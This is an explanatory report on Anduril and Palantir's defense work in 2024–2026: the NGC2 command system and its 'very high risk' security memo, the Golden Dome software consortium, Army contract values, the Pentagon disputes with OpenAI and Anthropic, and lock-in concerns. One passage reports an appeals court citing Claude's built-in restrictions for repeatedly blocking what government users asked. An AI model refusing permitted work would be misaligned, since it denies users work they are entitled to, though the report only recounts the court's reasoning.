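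Anduril's partners were Palantir, Microsoft and four smaller companies: Striveworks, Govini, Instant Connect Enterprise and Research Innovations. OpenAI, SpaceX, Scale AI and Saronic were not on the team. Palantir worked under Anduril on this award, the reverse of their roles on the Army's TITAN ground station.

Anduril entered the Army's competitive experiments for NGC2 in late 2023, according to Breaking Defense's *Army awards ‘Team Anduril’ nearly $100M to lead NGC2 prototype*. The project predates the December 2024 partnership, though the partnership may have helped shape this team. In March 2025 a battalion tried an early version at Fort Irwin in California, and soldiers reported faster communications and more complete data. The Army then extended the work to a whole division, which has several brigades.

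The Army gave Anduril only part of the program. In December 2024 Mark Kitz, the official in charge, had described a "team of teams" with no single leader, and on the day the Army announced Anduril's award, it also opened a competition for work with other units. It later signed a second agreement, for $26 million, to supply a data layer to the 25th Infantry Division, according to the U.S. Army's *Army announces additional competitive award for Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2)*.

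### The security memo of September 5

Seven weeks after the award, the Army security official responsible for deciding whether NGC2 was safe enough to use judged the prototype a "very high risk". The official, Gabriele Chiulli, was chief technology officer in the office of the Army's chief information officer. Breaking Defense obtained Chiulli's memo and reported on it at the start of October.

The memo identified three main failures, which Stone (2025), in *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'*, describes:

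- Any authorized user could open every application and all the data, whatever the user's clearance or duties.
- The system did not log what users did.
- It hosted applications from outside companies that the Army had not checked for security. One had 25 serious flaws in its code. Three more each had over 200 possible vulnerabilities that somebody still had to assess.

Each failure makes the others worse. An intruder might get in through a flaw in an unchecked application. With no limits on access, a single stolen account would open everything, including classified material, and without logs investigators could not determine what the intruder had taken. This is why Chiulli warned that an enemy could gain lasting access that nobody would detect. The figure of over 200 for each of three applications counts items awaiting review, some of which might have turned out to be harmless.

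Chiulli blamed haste as well as code, complaining in the memo of "a rush to get capabilities into the system without actual oversight", which Pomerleau quotes in *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*. Anduril, which was proud of its speed, had a prototype working in a field test eight weeks after winning the contract. It later reported that soldiers at Fort Carson in Colorado had used the new system to fire 26 howitzer missions, much faster than crews with the old equipment. Those results don't contradict the memo, because a system can send orders to a gun in seconds and still let the wrong people read them.

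Anduril responded that the memo was an "outdated snapshot" and that the team had already dealt with the problems in the normal course of development. Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its own platform. That may be true, but it addresses only part of the complaint. Soldiers would use the combined system, and a lack of access limits or logs would endanger their data even if Palantir's code had no flaws.

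The Army defended both the program and the memo. Its chief information officer, Leonel Garciga, who was Chiulli's supervisor, said the review had helped the Army and the vendor sort through the vulnerabilities and reduce the risks. In *Army Discovers, Immediately Resolves NGC2 Cybersecurity Risks*, Collins (2025) took this to mean that the problems were over. A day later, Garciga told Reuters more cautiously that the team had fixed many issues within days or weeks but that one application still had some vulnerabilities. A security review of an early prototype is meant to find faults. But the public had to rely on the Army and the company for word of the repairs, and both wanted the program to succeed. Investors were not reassured at first, and Palantir's shares fell 7.5 percent on the day of Garciga's interview.

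By August 2026 the Army was describing a much stricter process. NGC2 had grown to more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors, built around Lattice. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) reported that each application went through code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before soldiers could use it. The Army had excluded vendors that could not meet its security requirements. In one recent test, monitoring tools detected unusual behavior in an application and automatically isolated it while investigators checked whether someone had compromised it.

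These measures address the complaint about unchecked applications more directly than the one about who can see what. The division had also found that tight security can hinder soldiers. An earlier version of the tablet software made them repeatedly type long passwords while wearing combat gloves in moving vehicles, until commanders pressed the vendors for a single login with further controls in the background. During the 2026 exercise at Fort Irwin, some soldiers temporarily lost access to parts of the system when connections failed, and others kept whiteboard maps as a backup while they learned to use the system.

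## 2026: larger contracts and the Golden Dome software consortium

In 2026 the Army began buying the Anduril and Palantir command software it had been trying out. Both companies were also working in a new group that officials call a consortium. The Pentagon oversees this group, which includes three of the primes and is separate from the one the Financial Times described in 2024.

### The Golden Dome software consortium

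Golden Dome needs software that can collect reports from many radars and satellites and direct many kinds of weapons. The Missile Defense Agency, the Army and the Air Force already have their own command systems, and the hard part is connecting them. General Michael Guetlein, the program's director, calls the new software the "glue layer". General Gregory Guillot, the head of US Northern Command, told a House panel in March that it had to bring a dozen or more systems onto one screen so that operators could follow a missile from launch to final descent.

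Six companies started the work around September 2025, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Industry Consortium Conducts Live C2 Demonstration for Golden Dome*. Guetlein recalled them telling him that none of them could deliver the software alone but that together they could. The Pentagon later added Northrop Grumman, Lockheed Martin and Raytheon. Its spokesperson named those three and five others, Anduril, Palantir, Scale AI, Aalyria and Swoop, to the Potomac Officers Club, a networking organization for contractors, which published the list in *All About the DOW’s Unexpected, Novel Consortium Model for Golden Dome C2*. The ninth member is probably SpaceX. Capaccio (2026) reported in April, in *SpaceX, Anduril among companies to win Golden Dome contracts*, that people familiar with the matter had said it would join the group.

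The members decide among themselves what to build, when, and which member is best suited to each part. Every Thursday they brief Guetlein on the week's progress. If a member has not done its share, the others can vote it out, though Guetlein's chief engineer makes the final decision. As of mid-March they had not removed any members.

The Golden Dome software group is closer to a self-formed consortium than anything else Anduril and Palantir have joined since 2024. Unlike in a usual consortium, however, each of the original six companies has its own contract with the Pentagon, so no company signs for the group or answers for the whole system. Some reports, including *Anduril and Palantir reported to be leading on GOLDEN DOME software* (Molinelli, 2026), have described two members as leading. When asked whether any contractor was leading, Guetlein said the Pentagon itself was the lead integrator,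 which makes it responsible for fitting the parts together. The government also owns the technical baseline, the agreed design that everyone builds to, so it controls how the parts connect but does not necessarily own each company's code.

Todd Harrison, a defense analyst at the American Enterprise Institute, had not heard of the Pentagon developing technology this way before and thought it worth trying. Normally each agency builds its own system and then finds it too difficult to connect to the others. Companies that have to make their parts work together from the start must agree on common data formats, and none of them can later charge the government for access to a proprietary one.

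Sean DuGuay, an executive at the contractor Aretum, also likes the model but worries that some members may vote with an agenda. The incentive is easy to see. If two members both make software for tracking missiles, each stands to gain work when the other leaves. Members might equally protect a weak colleague whose vote they expect to need. The chief engineer can block an unfair expulsion, but may find it harder to notice that the members have agreed not to criticize one another. DuGuay wants written performance criteria and a way to settle disputes. (He has an interest of his own, since Aretum is trying to get into the program.)

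The public knows little about how well the software works. Guetlein said a live demonstration early in the year showed it to be "comparable" to what the Army and the Missile Defense Agency already had. Two large tests had followed by August, including one in June at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. According to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026), Lieutenant General Brian Gibson, the program's vice director, said the tests were meant to validate the software and new links between sensors and weapons, over longer distances than the military had tried before. In November the deputy director, Marcia Holmes, said the command system had "passed with flying colors".

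All three officials run the program, and they gave no figures for missiles tracked, errors or delays. "Comparable" is also a modest standard for software that is supposed to do what the older systems cannot. The demonstration does suggest that rival companies could assemble a working system in about six months, which had been uncertain. The next stage is harder, because Guetlein wants to start connecting interceptors by the summer of 2027 and have a first operational version in 2028.

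Funding may be a bigger obstacle than the software. For fiscal 2027 the Pentagon asked for only $398 million in ordinary funding for Golden Dome, plus $17.1 billion in one-time money that Congress would have to approve separately. Senate appropriators said this threatened the program, according to DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026), and proposed adding $9.4 billion to the ordinary budget instead. They also asked for an independent cost estimate. Guetlein puts the whole shield at $185 billion, while the Congressional Budget Office estimated $1.2 trillion over 20 years. Guetlein has declined to disclose the cost of the command software, so outsiders cannot tell how much the consortium's members earn from it.

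### What the Army has committed to buy

The Army was more open about its own awards. The largest was an enterprise contract worth up to $20 billion over ten years, which it gave Anduril on March 13. The contract sets a single set of terms and prices for ordering the company's products. The U.S. Army (2026) described the $20 billion as a maximum, not money it had obligated. The contract runs for five years, with an option to keep ordering for five more. It replaces more than 120 separate procurement actions, provides discounts on large orders, and removes the markup the government pays when it buys Anduril's products through another contractor.

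Gabriele Chiulli, who had called Anduril's NGC2 prototype a very high risk in a security memo six months earlier, was among the officials who endorsed this kind of contract. The Army also promised that the agreement would not replace competition in future programs.

On June 22, the Army made its first big decision under the agreement, choosing Anduril to lead the common data layer for NGC2. For about ten months, Anduril had tested one version of NGC2 with the 4th Infantry Division in Colorado while Lockheed Martin tested another with the 25th in Hawaii. Anduril would supply Lattice, Palantir would supply Foundry, and a smaller company, Raft, would supply tools for cataloging and converting data, according to the U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026). Officials gave no price because they made the award under the March agreement, according to Breaking Defense's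 *Army picks Anduril to lead Next Gen C2 common data layer baseline*. The Army had committed to a design, but the total cost would depend on how many units adopted it.

The next award committed money to a purchase rather than setting a spending ceiling. On September 1 the Army announced $192 million in delivery orders for eight TITAN ground stations, due over the following 18 months. Palantir received $127 million and Anduril $65 million, according to DefenseScoop's *Army’s TITAN platform moving into production phase with $192M delivery award* (2026). Anduril builds the vehicle-mounted hardware, while Palantir works with L3Harris and others on the rest.

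TITAN's software sifts satellite images and intercepted signals and recommends targets, which an analyst approves or rejects before they go to artillery units. During the July exercise at Fort Irwin, stations spread across the training area shared targets through Lattice. Palantir and Anduril had promised in December 2024 to connect their products in this way, though as part of a much larger data pipeline. Army leaders called the exercise a success, but the NGC2 hardware overheated in the desert, and soldiers cooled it with T-shirts soaked in ice water.

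On October 5 Anduril announced a contract worth up to $1.8 billion over five years to extend NGC2 to more units. The base period is worth $162.8 million, about 9 percent of the total, and mainly covers bringing the data layer to I Corps, which commands four divisions across the Pacific, according to DefenseScoop's *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years* (2026). The rest depends on the Army choosing to continue. The $1.8 billion should not be added to the $20 billion, because orders for NGC2 may count toward the March ceiling. The base period and the TITAN orders total about $355 million, which is a better guide than the maximum contract values to what the Army had agreed to buy through these awards by the autumn.

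### OpenAI and Anthropic go separate ways

OpenAI, which had first worked with Anduril on drone defense, reached a broader agreement with the Pentagon in early 2026 to make its models available inside secure military computing systems. Caitlin Kalinowski, a senior member of its robotics team, resigned over the agreement. In posts quoted in Michigan Public's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal*, Kalinowski accepted that AI has a role in national security but wrote that OpenAI had announced the deal before defining its limits well enough. Kalinowski also wrote that surveillance of Americans without a judge's oversight and lethal weapons that act without human authorization "deserved more deliberation than they got". OpenAI replied that the agreement ruled out domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

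Anthropic lost its military business after insisting on similar limits. It refused to relax contract terms that barred the use of its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or domestic surveillance, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk, a label that keeps the military and its contractors from using Claude. In August a federal judge in California called the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the label in a parallel case by two votes to one. The majority thought the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a security risk, partly because Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on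 Anthropic*). On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending on November 20 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

As the dispute grew, federal agencies turned to OpenAI and Google. The AI companies were competing for the same customer, and one could lose its place while the others stayed. Palantir had a stake in the outcome because it had offered Claude to defense agencies since 2024 and the label applies to contractors.

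### Which companies keep working together

If a bloc were forming, the same companies should repeatedly appear together. The table compares the reported consortium with the three most important later groups. A dash means that neither officials nor reporters named the company as a participant.

| Company | Reported consortium, December 2024 | Golden Dome bid, 2025 | Anduril's NGC2 team, 2025–26 | Golden Dome software consortium, 2026 |
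|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palantir | Organizer | Partner | Partner | Member |
| Anduril | Organizer | Partner | Leader | Member |
| SpaceX | In talks | Leader | – | Reported member |
| Scale AI | In talks | – | – | Member |
| OpenAI | In talks | – | – | – |
| Saronic | In talks | – | – | – |
| Microsoft | – | – | Partner | – |
| Striveworks, Govini, Instant Connect Enterprise, Research Innovations | – | – | Partners | – |
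| Raft | – | – | Data layer partner from June 2026 | – |
| Aalyria, Swoop | – | – | – | Members |
| Lockheed Martin | – | – | Led the competing team | Member |
| Northrop Grumman, Raytheon | – | – | – | Members |

Only Palantir and Anduril appear in all four columns. SpaceX appears in three if the reports about it are right, and OpenAI and Saronic appear only in the first. The first column is probably incomplete, since the Financial Times mentioned about a dozen companies but named only a few. Even so, the table shows that Palantir and Anduril keep working together while their partners change with the job.

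The last column is also weaker evidence of an alliance than it looks. In April 2025, Stone and Taylor of Reuters wrote that a win for the SpaceX group would be "a blow to the traditional contractors". A year later, three traditional contractors were building Golden Dome's software alongside Palantir and Anduril because the Pentagon had brought them in.

Members of the software consortium compete elsewhere in the same program. In April the Space Force awarded 12 companies contracts worth up to $3.2 billion in total for prototype space-based missile interceptors. Anduril, SpaceX, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman and Raytheon were among them. Anduril assembled another team for that work, including Impulse Space, K2 Space and Voyager Technologies. Airforce Technology's list of the partners did not include Palantir.

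Palantir and Anduril also compete directly. On July 7 NATO gave each of them and a third company, Athea, a contract to supply a trial version of the data platform for its future air command system. Each company will install its product in NATO's computing environments and make a final offer after the evaluation, and NATO will then choose one, according to *NATO accelerates transformation of Air Command and Control with key contract awards* (2026), published by NCIA, the alliance's technology agency. Fifteen days earlier, the US Army had confirmed Palantir and Anduril as partners on a data layer for its command system.

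### Market power and lock-in

The NATO contest is evidence against the idea of a bloc, but it also raises a competition problem. Antitrust law generally allows a joint bid when the partners can offer something that none of them could offer alone, but a joint bid is more suspect when they could have bid against each other. Palantir and Anduril can evidently each offer a command platform, so the Army may receive one fewer bid when they team up. The harm in the NGC2 case was limited because Lockheed supplied a real alternative and the Army tested both for months. The partners could also argue that Lattice is stronger in the field and Foundry at headquarters, and that the Army needs both.

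The six original companies had the standard justification for working together on the Golden Dome software, that none could do the job alone. The voting rule is harder to justify because companies that can expel a competitor might use that power to keep business for themselves, so it matters that a government engineer decides. The members also learn about one another's work every week while several of them are competing over interceptors.

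New companies can compete for Golden Dome orders through SHIELD, a Missile Defense Agency contract. More than 2,400 companies hold places on the contract, which has a ceiling of $151 billion, according to GovCon Wire's *Anduril, Palantir Help Advance Golden Dome Software*. A place does not guarantee orders, and a newcomer offering command software would have to fit that software into a design that the consortium's members are already building.

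Lock-in is the more serious concern, and Lockheed's experience shows how it develops. Lockheed still leads the 25th Infantry Division's overall system but now has to help install its competitor's data layer there, according to DefenseScoop's *Army taps Anduril as lead for NGC2 common data layer baseline*. Each application connected to that layer, and each unit trained on it, makes a later change more expensive. The same could happen with Golden Dome, whose command software might spread to American forces overseas, according to Aviation Week's *Wider Roles Eyed For Golden Dome Command And Control*.

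Officials and the companies reply that open interfaces prevent this. If every part connects through published standards, the government can replace one supplier's part with another's. Guetlein says he can "unplug one provider and plug in a new" one at any point. Anduril makes a similar case for NGC2, writing that "no single company should control every element" of the Army's command system.

That answer is convincing for the applications but less so for the data layer, which Anduril and Palantir supply. An open interface lets a rival connect to Lattice, but replacing Lattice would mean moving the data, rebuilding the connections and retraining the soldiers who use it.

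The 25th Infantry Division is now making such a replacement, from Lockheed's data layer to Anduril's. In June, Anduril expected to finish by the end of the year. If it does, the Army will have shown that it can change data layers in about six months, at least in one division that had used the old layer for less than a year and had the outgoing supplier's help. A later switch away from Anduril would be much larger, because the Army plans to put NGC2 in all 11 of its divisions within five years. Army Secretary Dan Driscoll has told senators he wants it done in two or three.
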